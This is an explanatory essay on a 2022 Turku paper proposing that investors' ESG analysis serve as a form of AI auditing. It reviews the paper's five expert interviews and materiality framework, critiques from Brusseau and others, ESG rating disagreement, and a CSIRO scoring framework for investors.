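# Investors' ESG analysis as a tool for AI auditing: the argument of Matti Mäntymäki and his co-authors

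## What did the authors propose, and why did they turn to investors?

Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022), of the University of Turku in Finland, proposed in *What about investors?* that investors who already judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria could use the same analysis to check how those companies handle artificial intelligence. Companies had published plenty of AI ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways of telling whether they followed them, and the researchers offered ESG analysis as a partial solution. They explored the idea through five expert interviews and saw it as one part of a wider system of AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and processes by which an organisation directs and controls its development and use of AI.

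Ethics-based AI auditing is a structured check of whether an organisation's conduct with AI is consistent with stated ethical principles or norms. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) write that an auditor may examine the rationale behind a system's decisions, review its source code, or study the effects of its outputs. The auditor can be a public body, an outside contractor or a department of the company itself, so long as it works independently of day-to-day management. Such an audit differs from a legal compliance check because it covers what a company ought to do beyond what the law requires.

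ESG analysis is an investor's assessment of a company on environmental, social and governance criteria alongside its finances. The environmental criteria cover natural resources, emissions and waste, and an obvious concern with AI is the electricity that heavy computing uses. The social criteria cover how a company treats its workers, its customers and anyone else its products affect, including layoffs after automation and the risks that self-driving cars pose to pedestrians. The governance criteria cover how the company runs itself, from board composition to corruption, including whether anyone at the firm is responsible for making sure it follows its AI principles. Many investors rely on ESG ratings from specialised agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics, though the agencies often disagree about the same company.

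Much of the argument also depends on the term "material". An issue is material if it could affect a company's future financial performance, and so matters to an investor. Share prices suggest that investors do distinguish material issues from others. *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?* (2021), an analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that the market reacts only to ESG news that sustainability accounting standards identify as financially material for the company's industry. It also cites a Bank of America Merrill Lynch study of 24 major ESG controversies at large US companies between 2014 and 2019, which put the total loss of market value at $534 billion.

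Minkkinen and colleagues use "ESG investing" in a narrow sense, as a way of managing risk to secure financial returns. They distinguish it from socially responsible investing, such as avoiding tobacco shares out of personal conviction, and from impact investing, such as funding renewable energy to bring about a particular social or environmental benefit. The categories overlap a little, since a pension fund may drop "sin stocks" because the public expects it to, and the authors allow that ethical reasons can play a part in an ESG decision without being its main driver. On this definition, an ESG investor has reason to care about a harmful AI system only to the extent that the harm might lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers for the company.

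The authors propose using ESG methods to audit AI. This differs from using AI to perform ESG analysis, for instance by having software read sustainability reports. When they searched two academic databases for earlier work that used ESG methods to audit AI, they found only a few relevant papers, all from 2021.

### The argument for investors

The argument starts from what researchers call the translation problem, which is that broad ethical principles give developers very little guidance on what to build. At the time of writing there were at least 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and an earlier review had found that they largely agreed on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Fairness is the hardest of these to translate. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reports that one computer scientist has described at least 21 mathematical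 definitions of it. Some require similar outcomes for different groups and others require similar treatment for similar individuals, so a lender could meet one standard while failing the other.

Auditing was supposed to close the gap, but auditors had no standard metrics for a system's fairness or transparency, and companies had little incentive to let auditors examine their systems. Mökander and Floridi, who favour ethics-based auditing, list 16 constraints on it, including that auditors may lack the access they need and that nobody has settled who audits whom.

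The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when the three authors wrote, and they expected it to cover mainly high-risk systems and, like any binding law, to set only a minimum standard. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As the lawyer Jesper Nevalainen notes in *Responsible AI*, it also regulates generative AI and large language models. This wider scope raises the minimum, but the authors' point still holds because a company can obey the law and still handle AI badly.

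The authors suggest that investors might push companies to do more than the law requires, because investors have the financial power to influence how companies operate and govern themselves. The proposal draws on stakeholder theory, the view in management research that companies should create value for customers, employees and communities as well as shareholders, and that outside pressure forces them to adjust. Investors had also grown more attentive to companies' nonfinancial disclosures. In *Taking the responsible use of AI into account in ESG analyses*, a master's thesis on the same subject, Niukkanen (2021) cites an Ernst & Young survey in which the share of institutional investors making structured evaluations of these disclosures rose from 32 percent in 2018 to 72 percent in 2020. Niukkanen argues that even investors unmoved by harm to society should include AI in their evaluations,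 because it can damage a company's reputation and value. Niukkanen's example is Amazon's recruiting software, which the company began developing in 2014 and abandoned by 2018 because it was biased against women, having been trained mostly on men's résumés.

This step of the argument has the least support. The 2022 paper gives four reasons why investors took up ESG: evidence on returns, the changing preferences of consumers and clients, a longer-term view of risk, and new reporting rules. These reasons explain why investors consider ESG issues, but not whether companies behave differently as a result. The evidence on returns is also somewhat unclear. The authors cite a meta-analysis of more than 2,000 studies, most of which found a positive correlation between ESG and financial performance, but then explain the finding by saying that companies with higher ratings earned returns *comparable*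 to those of companies with lower ones. Comparable returns would mean that investors lose nothing by choosing companies with higher ratings, which is a weaker claim than that they earn more.

The last step, probably the most distinctive part of the paper, concerns what is being checked. AI audits often test one algorithmic system at a time against particular requirements. An investor buys part of a company, which may develop or use many such systems, and therefore has to ask about the processes that apply across them. For example, an audit that clears a bank's credit-scoring model doesn't show how the bank decides which models to audit, but an ESG analyst could ask management about that. However, an auditor with access to the code can find faults that won't appear in any annual report. The authors therefore present ESG analysis as a complement to existing AI audits.

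AI auditing lacked both a standard to audit against and a reason for companies to undergo it, and the authors hoped that ESG analysis might help with both. ESG analysis seems better suited to providing the reason. ESG reporting had its own guidelines by then, and 84 percent of the world's 250 largest companies used some external framework for their sustainability reports, but those frameworks still left companies room to choose which issues to report. AI was a newer subject with less guidance. Later researchers have tried to set out what investors should ask about it. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) presents a framework that investors can use to assess a company's AI.

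### What an investor can do about it

An investor with doubts about a company's AI can act on them in three ways. Exclusion, also called negative screening, takes the least work. A fund keeps certain companies out of its portfolio, and once it has set the rule for which ones, it has little research left to do. But a fund that holds no shares in a company cannot vote as a shareholder, and a simple rule is hard to set because companies in very different industries use AI for very different purposes.

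The investor can instead include ESG in the financial analysis. The analyst considers how the company handles AI alongside the traditional financial measures, and judges the company either on its own or against its competitors. Weak control over AI counts as a risk, so the investor may buy fewer shares or insist on a lower price. Researchers associate this approach with higher costs than ordinary investing, and applying it to AI also requires information that analysts can compare across companies.

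Active ownership means using a shareholder's position to change a company's conduct, through talks with management, proposals and votes. Investors have already done this on climate change. *How ESG Issues Become Financially Material to Corporations and Their Investors* (Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim, 2019) describes how investors worried about the move away from fossil fuels began pressing oil and gas companies to report on how it would affect their business. In 2017, ExxonMobil's shareholders voted for such a report despite management's opposition. Shareholders could demand a similar report on AI.

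Minkkinen and colleagues do not rank the three, but they put most of their hope in evaluating companies, which they call "a powerful lever". They say much less about what a shareholder should do after a company does badly in an evaluation.

### How an AI harm becomes a material issue

If ESG investors act on material issues, the proposal depends on AI becoming a material issue. In *Pathways to Materiality* (2019), Jean Rogers, the founder of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), and George Serafeim of Harvard Business School describe materiality as a "process of becoming" with five stages: status quo, catalyst, stakeholder response, company response and regulatory response. The Turku authors adopt these stages but don't apply them to an AI case, so the example that follows is invented.

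Several home insurers use AI to pick out claims for fraud checks. At all of them, the software holds up claims from immigrant neighbourhoods far more often than the fraud rate there justifies. Nobody outside the companies currently knows this. A customer notices a late payment but can't see the pattern, share prices don't reflect it, and an ESG analyst has no financial reason to ask about it.

The catalyst might be an insurer that adjusts its software to delay twice as many claims and keeps the savings. It might also be a journalist who obtains the claims data, even if the insurers have changed nothing. Either event widens the gap between what the companies do and what the public will accept. The issue is still not material at this point, and Freiberg and colleagues point out that a company that goes further than its rivals may even outperform them for a while.

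The stakeholder response comes when newspapers, campaigners and politicians take up the story and focus on the insurer that stands out. Its shares fall, and the issue is now material for that one company. In the company response, it apologises and withdraws the software, while the insurers' trade association drafts a code of conduct, hoping to prevent a law. Investors now have their first sign that the whole industry might end up paying. Shares in other insurers may slip, though one with a good record could escape or even gain. If the code satisfies nobody, the regulatory response follows. A new law requires every insurer to test its claims software for bias, which makes the issue material for all of them. In the later version of the framework, innovation can have the same effect, for example if a rival wins customers with demonstrably fair claims handling.

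Freiberg and colleagues apply the stages to a similar real case, in which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent. Reports of the practice went back to 2015, but it became a mainstream scandal only in March 2018, after a whistle-blower came forward. Under stakeholder response, they list a one-day fall of more than $100 billion in Facebook's market value on 26 July 2018. That was four months after the story broke, so the fall may have had other causes. Mark Zuckerberg apologised and promised to limit developers' access to user data. The Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine in 2019 and California passed a privacy act. But no major federal regulation followed, and Freiberg and colleagues count Facebook as a case without a meaningful regulatory response, showing that an issue can stall before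 it changes the rules for everyone.

Two features of the framework make it awkward to apply to AI. First, Freiberg and colleagues hold that the *perceived* gap between business and society matters more for materiality than the true one, and people can easily miss a gap when an opaque algorithm causes it. Second, investors may get a financial reason to care only long after the harm begins. In the insurance case, customers are waiting for their money from the first stage, but investors have no such reason until the third. Investors could do better by watching for issues that are becoming material, as Freiberg and colleagues recommend, but that takes someone who can recognise an AI problem before newspapers report it.

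The framework generalises from eight years of field work with SASB, which sorted more than 2,000 pairings of industries and issues into material and immaterial. Its authors concede that it will not fit every pairing, and Serafeim disclosed equity stakes in two firms that use the methodology. The framework describes common routes reasonably well but is less reliable for predicting whether AI will take one.

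### Where the paper came from

Matti Mäntymäki is a professor at the University of Turku whose fields include responsible AI, AI governance, social media and blockchain. The paper came from the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) project, of which Mäntymäki was principal investigator from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, the project had a budget of about €4.25 million and funding from the public agency Business Finland. Its partners were the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration and five companies, including the consultancies Solita and Siili Solutions. Besides developing governance practices for AI, the partners were to find out how to turn them into products and services. This commercial aim may partly explain the paper's insistent focus on who would have a reason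 to want an audit.

The interviews have a more modest origin. Niukkanen completed the master's thesis in August 2021 under Minkkinen's supervision, and it too draws on five interviews with Finnish professionals in responsible AI and ESG investing, very likely the same five. The journal *AI & Society* received the paper that December and published it online in March 2022. (The printed issue is from 2024, so some lists give that year.)

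According to the paper, all three authors helped conceive and design the study, so the argument should not be treated as Mäntymäki's alone. Niukkanen prepared the material, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the first drafts of the findings and of the sections on ESG investing. Minkkinen wrote the first drafts of everything else, and Mäntymäki commented on the manuscript.

Mäntymäki has since returned to the subject of investors, but only briefly, in a 2024 review by Laine and colleagues that also came out of AIGA. The review covers 93 studies of ethics-based AI auditing and sorts their intended audiences into six groups: developers and deployers, the wider public, researchers, auditors, users and regulators. It describes investors and funders, who are not among the six, as "a neglected stakeholder group" that may be highly interested in audit information, and recommends them as a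 subject for future research. The 2022 paper is one of the 93 studies but appears under none of the six headings. The search included only studies published before March 2022, so the finding of neglect doesn't cover later work.

The newer projects deal with other topics. Forward-Looking AI Governance, which runs from 2024 to 2026, has the bank OP and the pension insurer Veritas among its partners. The University of Turku's *Projects* describes it as research on generative AI and the governance needs of banks and insurers, with no mention of how they invest. *What about investors?* is the only title on the subject among the publications from 2023 to 2026 on the university's profile of Mäntymäki.

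## What did the interviewed experts say, and what did the authors conclude?

The paper's evidence comes from five interviews that Niukkanen held over Microsoft Teams between 30 March and 11 June 2021. Two interviewees were chief executives of companies that make AI products. The other three were responsible-investment specialists at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager. All were senior Finnish professionals, and the interviews were in Finnish and lasted between 34 and 52 minutes. The thesis and the 2022 paper list the same interview lengths to the minute and share many quotations, which confirms that they draw on the same five interviews.

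Niukkanen contacted 28 people to find five interviewees. Six declined and 17 apparently never replied. Of the six who declined, one said they were too busy and the other five said their organisations had not considered the topic yet.

The interviews were semi-structured: Niukkanen had a prepared list of questions but could reorder them, skip some and follow up on interesting answers. The questions covered which ESG risks the experts associated with AI, how well existing scoring methods suited AI, and whether investors checked that a company had AI principles. Niukkanen included the questions about principles so that the subject would come up even if investors never thought about it. The experts' remarks on principles therefore don't show that they were already thinking about the subject.

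Niukkanen then used thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in interviews. The researcher reads the transcripts several times and gives short labels, called codes, to passages that seem relevant. A complaint that investors have no guidelines might get the code "no standard". The researcher groups related codes into themes, checks the themes against the transcripts and names them. A theme doesn't have to come up often, because the researcher judges it by whether it helps answer the research question. This suits a new subject, but a theme can then rest on one person's remark, and two researchers can sort the same remarks differently.

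The thesis has two main themes, understanding AI and measuring its impact, with AI principles as a subtheme of measurement. The paper by Minkkinen and colleagues has three: awareness of AI issues, measuring AI impacts, and governing AI processes. They built the governance theme largely from the thesis's material on principles, and cut most of its material on market perceptions of AI. The new structure is probably more useful to readers interested in AI governance, but it didn't involve any new interviews.

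### Awareness of AI issues

All five experts said the responsible use of AI was not an everyday topic for investors. Investors mostly saw AI as a source of efficiency, including in their own work, where it could pick out the few relevant figures from a hundred pages of ESG data.

Investors began asking about a company's AI after a scandal. The bank's specialist said that people "pay attention to it when an issue comes out in public", and then start to wonder about the other companies they have invested in. The asset manager's specialist pointed out that companies can deploy the same AI product worldwide, so a problem in one country may become material everywhere at once. One of the chief executives expected rating agencies to add the topic after enough such cases.

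The thesis reports an exception that the paper leaves out. The asset manager's specialist said that where AI was central to a company's business, it had already come up as the most important responsibility risk and had a large effect on the company's score. So at least some investors were looking at AI companies case by case. Other companies were harder to assess. The pension insurer's specialist said that if AI is just one of the ways a company does things, it is "very challenging to grasp it from the outside".

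The experts mostly thought companies should identify the problems themselves, because the issues differ so much between industries. A media company's recommendation system may trap its users in filter bubbles, for instance, which is hardly a concern for a manufacturer. But the asset manager's specialist doubted that companies always recognise the risks of their own systems, and warned that a large penalty could surprise an investor.

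### Measuring AI impacts

Every expert could name ways AI might do harm, such as making biased decisions or using consumers as unwilling sources of training data, but none knew of an established way to measure such harms. The bank's specialist said that, as far as they knew, "there is no standard for investors".

The experts disagreed about whether existing ESG ratings could be used to audit AI. One of the chief executives was the most optimistic, having found "a lot of suitable indicators", and gave whistleblowing as an example. Ratings already cover whether employees can report misconduct anonymously, which a developer who notices a biased algorithm needs to be able to do. The asset manager's specialist thought that the agencies had the resources to adapt their ratings but would struggle to cover AI comprehensively. The pension insurer's specialist said that current ratings fitted AI "pretty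 poorly". The bank's specialist couldn't think of a suitable rating and blamed this on not knowing enough about AI.

Niukkanen noticed that the optimist worked in AI and the more cautious experts in investment. This could mean that the ratings were better than the investors realised. The bank's specialist similarly recalled portfolio managers who used to dismiss ESG while already analysing how companies were governed. But the optimist may equally have underestimated how hard it is to turn a sensible indicator into a score. A whistleblowing channel, for example, is useful only if someone recognises the bias.

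The experts also discussed whether AI needed its own category. The pension insurer's specialist said it would if AI developed into something like Skynet, the hostile superintelligence in the *Terminator* films, but that for now investors could evaluate it like any other part of a business. The chief executive who liked the existing indicators also preferred to adapt them rather than add a category. Minkkinen and colleagues leave the question open, suggesting that AI governance could go into the existing social and governance categories, have its own category, or share one with other technology.

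### Governing AI processes

Most investors were still unfamiliar with published AI principles, and a company without any lost little. The experts still considered them a good sign, but disagreed about how good. The asset manager's specialist was fairly trusting, saying that if a company has principles, "everyone believes that they are followed until proven otherwise", and that once it has published them, somebody has to monitor them. No investor can be an expert on every risk, so evidence that a company has at least recognised the problem has some value.

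The chief executive who had praised the existing indicators was more suspicious, and thought "probably the worst possible outcome" would be for investors to tick a box for published principles without asking whether anyone applied them. Analysts, in this expert's view, should also ask how the company puts the principles into practice.

The suspicious view seems better, because companies can publish ethical principles to look responsible without acting on them, a practice known as ethics washing. This possibility came up in the interviews as "ethical greenwashing". A company could exaggerate its good conduct and draw investors' attention away from its problems, and investors who knew little about AI would have trouble noticing. The bank's specialist was surprisingly relaxed about this, saying that investors have to see some bad examples to learn what matters.

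A lack of published principles is not very informative either. Perera, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG*, report on interviews with 28 listed companies, 17 of them based in Australia. About 40 percent had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10 percent had published one. Most of the companies with a policy would therefore have looked to an outside investor as if they had none.

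The other chief executive worried about competition. This expert thought principles suited ESG evaluations very well, but a company that took them too far might be seen in the market as "too ethical". Common rules for each industry would help by stopping less scrupulous rivals from profiting. The expert believed that responsible companies would win in the end. The head of an AI company might naturally hope so, but the interviews contain no evidence for it.

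### Four bottlenecks

Minkkinen and colleagues identify four bottlenecks that keep ESG analysis from working as an AI audit. The most serious is probably that people become aware of a problem only after it has caused harm. The public learned of the bias in Amazon's recruiting software only in 2018, and until then outside investors had nothing to react to. The authors worry more about areas such as health care, where a failure may do widespread and irreversible damage before anyone asks questions.

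Investors also lack usable metrics for whole companies. A data scientist can measure whether one lending model approves men and women at similar rates, but there is no obvious way to combine such results into a figure for a bank with dozens of models. People have since tried to measure companies directly. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), which describes an assessment tool that its developers adapted for investors, includes the "percentage of defined AI roles and responsibilities" as a metric. An analyst could compare that percentage across companies, but a company could presumably reach 100 percent by writing job descriptions, regardless of how its software affected customers.

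The supply chain is another bottleneck, because many companies buy their AI from others. An engineering company, for example, might use purchased software to rank job applicants. The vendor may have licensed the underlying model from a second firm, which trained it on data from a third. The pension insurer's specialist said that in such cases the investor ends up asking how the company manages its suppliers. The engineering company may have an excellent supplier code of conduct and still not know that the software ranks women lower. Perera and colleagues found that companies, too, can overlook their supply chains when managing AI risks.

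Finally, companies have little guidance on trade-offs. The authors' example is that a company can't maximise both privacy and transparency. Niukkanen mentions a related conflict, in which a company gathers excessive data to make its decisions fairer. For instance, a lender may have to record its customers' ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally, and some customers will object. If an investor scores fairness and privacy separately, the lender gains on one and loses on the other, and the investor can learn little from the total about whether the lender's choice was reasonable.

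The interviews support some of these bottlenecks better than others. Several experts described reactive awareness and the lack of standards, and one described the supply-chain problem. Niukkanen's list of questions included one about what to do when principles conflict, but neither the thesis nor the paper quotes an answer. The trade-offs bottleneck therefore seems to come mainly from earlier research.

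The authors also expected standard metrics to work better for environmental and social criteria than for governance. This is awkward for their proposal, because the company-wide processes they wanted ESG analysts to examine fall mostly under governance.

### Companies know more than investors

Several of these problems stem from what the pension insurer's specialist called "asymmetrical knowledge". The specialist compared the investor to a patient who can't really argue when a dentist says that some teeth need filling. Investors could analyse a grocery chain without much special training, but few had the expertise to analyse AI.

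The experts thought that some companies might exploit this for short-term profit. Minkkinen and colleagues ask how much investors would need to know about AI to judge a company rigorously, and how much of the work they could leave to rating agencies. They wonder whether agencies that specialise in AI might emerge. An agency would still depend heavily on what companies disclose, and sometimes companies may have little to disclose. Perera and colleagues invited more than 100 companies to join their study, and those that refused often said their responsible AI work was immature. Better-trained analysts would help more with a company that hides what it knows than with one that has never examined its own use of AI.

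### How much can five interviews show?

Five is a small number of interviewees, but not an absurdly small one. Researchers often judge whether they have done enough interviews by "saturation", the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of 60 interviews in which 70 percent of all the themes had appeared after six interviews and 92 percent after twelve.

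The Turku study probably needed a larger sample than that. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* points out that the 60 interviewees were relatively similar and the research aims were focused, and that mixed groups and broader subjects are likely to need larger samples. Niukkanen asked broad questions of two quite different groups. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) looked at five studies that used online interviews and found that it took 15 to 23 interviews to reach 90 percent of the codes. They add that a larger sample may be needed when interviewees know less about the subject, and the bank's specialist admitted to knowing too little.

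If a few Finnish investors had already worked out a good way to assess AI, Niukkanen's interviews with three investors could easily have missed them. Even if 10 percent of investors had such a method, the chance that none of three randomly chosen investors had one would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Niukkanen didn't choose the three at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The finding that awareness was low is more solid than the sample size suggests. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and even they said that investors rarely considered it. The refusals also suggest that awareness was low. The disagreement about ratings is much weaker evidence, since it is one person's opinion against another's.

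There are other reasons for caution. Niukkanen analysed the interviews alone, translated the quotations and deleted the recordings and transcripts, so nobody can code them again. The university's AI governance project assigned the topic, which Niukkanen disclosed as a possible source of bias. Niukkanen also acknowledges that investors in other countries may have been further ahead, and that the interviewees included no venture capitalists, who are often among the first to finance AI start-ups.

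The interviews also took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The experts' comments on investors' awareness therefore describe early 2021, and investors have since become much more concerned about AI. The experts' complaint about missing standards still applied in 2024, when Perera and colleagues wrote that two of the main sustainability reporting standards had no specific guidance on AI risks.

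Minkkinen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the study can "at best" offer "initial theoretical abstractions", and that they do not attempt to generalise. They cite *Generalizing Generalizability in Information Systems Research* (Lee and Baskerville, 2003), an essay that distinguishes statistical generalisation from a sample from other kinds, including those that involve theory. Five interviews can suggest the idea that scandals drive investors' awareness of AI, which other researchers could test elsewhere, but they can't show what share of investors behave that way. The researchers are less careful in the abstract, where they write that "AI is still a relatively unknown topic for investors" without mentioning that the investors were three people in Finland.

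## Can ESG scoring measure how responsibly a company uses AI?

James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, had argued that ESG ratings did not suit AI a year before Niukkanen's interviewees disagreed about the question. Brusseau (2020), in *AI Human Impact*, describes ESG criteria as a product of the industrial economy, made for judging what companies do to groups such as farmers or factory workers. AI companies start from personal data, so in Brusseau's view the main danger is that a company will use what it knows about one person to steer that person. *Why ESG Investing Needs to be Updated for the AI Economy*, a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a skier at the top of a difficult run who gets a text message from a health insurer saying that skiing it will raise the premium. Brusseau admits that it's unclear whether this makes the skier more or less free, but objects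 that nothing in a standard ESG rating would lead an analyst to consider the question.

Brusseau's alternative has nine indicators: three on personal freedom (autonomy, dignity and privacy), three on social wellbeing (fairness, solidarity and sustainability) and three on whether the technology can be trusted (performance, safety and accountability). An analyst scores each from 0 to 2 and adds up the results. Performance is included because investors want to make money. In the published version (2021), Brusseau also promises to help investors act on their own values, which goes beyond the risk management that Minkkinen and colleagues mean by ESG investing.

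The indicators are hard to score. Brusseau concedes that no company reports on its effect on users' autonomy, and the examples show how much an analyst would have to decide alone. Facebook keeps people scrolling by rationing "likes", but it also lets someone set up a business and find customers within hours. One analyst could reasonably give it 0 for autonomy and another 2. Adding up the scores is also a problem, because a good score for performance can make up for a bad one for dignity, even though a manipulative product that works well is presumably worse than one that doesn't work.

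Brusseau's contrast between groups and individuals also seems too sharp. A woman whom Amazon's recruiting software marked down could not have seen the bias in her own result. Detecting it requires comparing many women with many men, as ESG analysts already do for pay. The contrast between "cement and smokestacks" and "pixels and digital exhaust" is also outdated, since AI now relies on data centres that take a great deal of cement to build. Traditional ESG criteria are well suited to assessing rising emissions, water use and local opposition to data centres, which Richter (2026), in *The ESG Risks Clouding the Magnificent Seven's AI Boom*, lists among the main risks at the largest US technology companies.

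The objection still holds for autonomy and dignity. Brusseau imagines chatbots that ease depression in elderly patients who believe they are talking to a human. The patients may well feel better and nobody complains, so an ESG analyst would have nothing to count, even though the company is deceiving the patients.

### Where AI would go in a rating

Minkkinen and colleagues suggested three places for AI in ESG criteria. The least disruptive is inside the existing social and governance pillars, but this would scatter the results. An analyst would record a bank's biased lending model under social criteria and the lack of anyone responsible for it under governance, and no single figure would show how the bank handles AI. A separate AI pillar would produce that figure, but if all four pillars counted equally, AI would make up a quarter of the score of a gravel company that hardly uses it. A wider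 technology pillar could include privacy and cybersecurity, which are difficult to separate from AI, but excellent security might then offset a biased model in the score.

Rating agencies can assess AI both within their main ESG rating and separately. Morningstar Sustainalytics includes AI in its main rating under existing issues such as product governance. Its separate assessment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), compares the developers Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions of trustworthy AI, including integrity, accountability and transparency.

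### Why agencies disagree about the same company

The choice of pillar mostly affects how much AI counts towards the total, which is probably not the main obstacle to a reliable score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six agencies. On a scale where 0 means two agencies' ratings are unrelated and 1 means they move perfectly together, the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

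They traced the disagreement to three sources. Agencies differ in scope, which is the set of issues they include, so one may count lobbying while another ignores it. They differ in measurement, so one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. They also differ in the weight they give each issue. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for 6 percent. The researchers also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well on individual issues.

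Their data come from the 2010s and don't show how far agencies disagree about AI. But responsible AI use looks hard to measure consistently, since one agency could count a company's policies, another its incidents and a third its audits. Even electricity, which is easy to meter, can produce conflicting emissions figures. Richter explains that a technology company can calculate the emissions from its purchased power in two ways. The location-based method uses the emissions of the local grid, and the market-based method reflects the company's choices about which electricity to buy. The market-based figure is often much lower. If agencies can reach different results about a data centre's power supply, they are unlikely to agree on whether a company's AI respects human dignity.

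### A scoring method from Australia

*Integrating ESG and AI*, the 2024 framework mentioned earlier, is meant to give investors a common method. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed it with the asset manager Alphinity. They cite the Turku paper as one of the few earlier studies written for investors, but note that it provides no tools.

The framework draws on the same talks with 28 companies that Perera and colleagues reported on. Of the companies invited, 34 percent declined, some because they lacked experience with AI, so the typical company may have been further behind than those that took part. The companies consistently named privacy and cybersecurity as the issues most material to AI. None raised human rights or modern slavery, which is partly why the developers based the detailed questions on Australia's eight AI ethics principles rather than on the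 companies' concerns.

The method has three parts. First, an investor judges how material a particular use of AI is, based on three things: its legal risk class, in a scheme adapted from the EU's AI Act; its impact level; and whether the risk affects one industry or the whole economy. The formula is

F = w₁R + w₂I + w₃S

where R, I and S are the scores for legal risk, impact and scope. The developers set all three weights to 1. A total of 2 or more means high materiality, from 1 to just under 2 means medium, and anything lower means low. The investor can change the thresholds or overrule the result. The paper doesn't explain how many points a label such as "medium risk" is worth, so a reader can't check why energy came out as the sector with the most material uses and telecommunications as the one with the least.

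The investor sets the impact level by counting how many of nine environmental and social topics the AI affects. Eight or nine make the impact high, four to seven medium, and three or fewer low. Benefits count the same as harms. In the developers' example, AI for credit scoring affects six topics, so its impact is medium. Its effects on carbon emissions and labour are bad, and its effects on the other four, including human rights and privacy, are mixed. The impact would still be medium if all six effects were good.

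The developers deliberately count positive and negative impacts alike, because investors care about opportunities as well as threats. That's reasonable for finding out where AI could affect profits. But a tool that improves eight topics gets the same "high" as a tool that damages eight, so the impact level can't be used to measure harm.

### Ten points for governance

The second part scores the company itself on ten governance indicators with equal weights. The thresholds suggest one point for each. A total of 8 or more is high, 4 to 7 is medium, and 3 or less is low. Suppose that an invented chain of department stores uses facial recognition to spot known shoplifters. An analyst might score it like this:

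| Indicator | What the analyst finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | The risk committee's duties include responsible AI | 1 |
| Board capability | One director used to run a software company | 1 |
| Public policy | The chain has published one that follows recognised standards | 1 |
| Sensitive uses | The policy requires senior approval for facial recognition | 1 |
| Targets | None | 0 |
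| Responsibility | The chief data officer oversees responsible AI | 1 |
| Employee awareness | Staff take a yearly course on AI and ethics | 1 |
| Integration | The policy doesn't extend to purchasing | 0 |
| Incidents | Managers log problems and report them internally | 1 |
| Public metrics | None | 0 |

The chain gets 7 points, a medium score. It then sets a target of training 90 percent of its staff and publishes its progress each year. This earns the points for targets and public metrics, which raises the chain's score to 9, a high score. None of this changes what happens in the shops, where the cameras may still wrongly pick out dark-skinned customers far more often than others.

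Equal weights make this worse because the director's background counts as much as the rule on facial recognition, although the rule is much more likely to protect a customer. The developers' only argument for equal weights is simplicity. Other weights would need justification too, and nobody seems to have data showing which of the ten indicators prevent harm. Equal weights matter little if an investor uses the total to decide which companies to question further. Ranking companies by the total is riskier, since the difference between 7 and 8 points may be a single training target.

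### Marks for disclosure

The cameras' error rate should come up in the third part, a "deep dive" of 42 questions under the eight ethics principles. About two-thirds of the questions draw on the EU's AI Act or on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The analyst scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the average for each principle determines its grade. An average of at least 4.5 is strong, at least 3 is moderate, at least 1.5 is weak, and anything lower is unacceptable. Here too, investors may decide on a different grade.

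The scores depend on how much the company discloses. An answer gets 0 if the company provides no evidence, 1 for minimal information, 2 to 4 for a moderate amount, and 5 for disclosure so thorough that an investor needs nothing more. A company that tests its systems carefully but publishes nothing would therefore get 0, while one that fully described its poor testing might score fairly well. An average can also hide a serious gap. A company that gets 5 each for measuring its AI risks, defining responsibilities and checking its suppliers, but 0 for telling outsiders about serious incidents, averages 3.75 and so counts as moderate on accountability.

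The developers also suggest metrics to guide the scoring, but some are ambiguous. One is the number of AI incidents a company reports to outsiders. A high number may mean that the company is unusually honest or that its AI keeps failing.

Scoring companies on what they publish is defensible, because investors can't assess what they can't see, and the developers openly hope the questions will push companies to publish more. An analyst who meets the managers can also ask for test results and take them into account. But the score then depends heavily on the analyst, and two investors who use the same questions may disagree about the same company because they measure the same thing differently, which Berg and colleagues found to be the main reason ESG ratings diverge.

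There is little evidence of use. Within a week of the launch in April 2024, more than 1,000 people had downloaded the report and around 100 had downloaded the toolkit. These downloads show interest, but not that anyone has based an investment on the results. The developers planned to survey the people who had downloaded it. They had refined the method for nearly five months with investors on their own team, which probably made it more practical. The paper doesn't include the harder test of whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer AI incidents.

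### The rating of Anthropic

By late 2026, Sustainalytics, a major rating agency, had rated the ESG risk of Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, as high. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, attributes the rating mainly to the company's exposure to risks in product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics.

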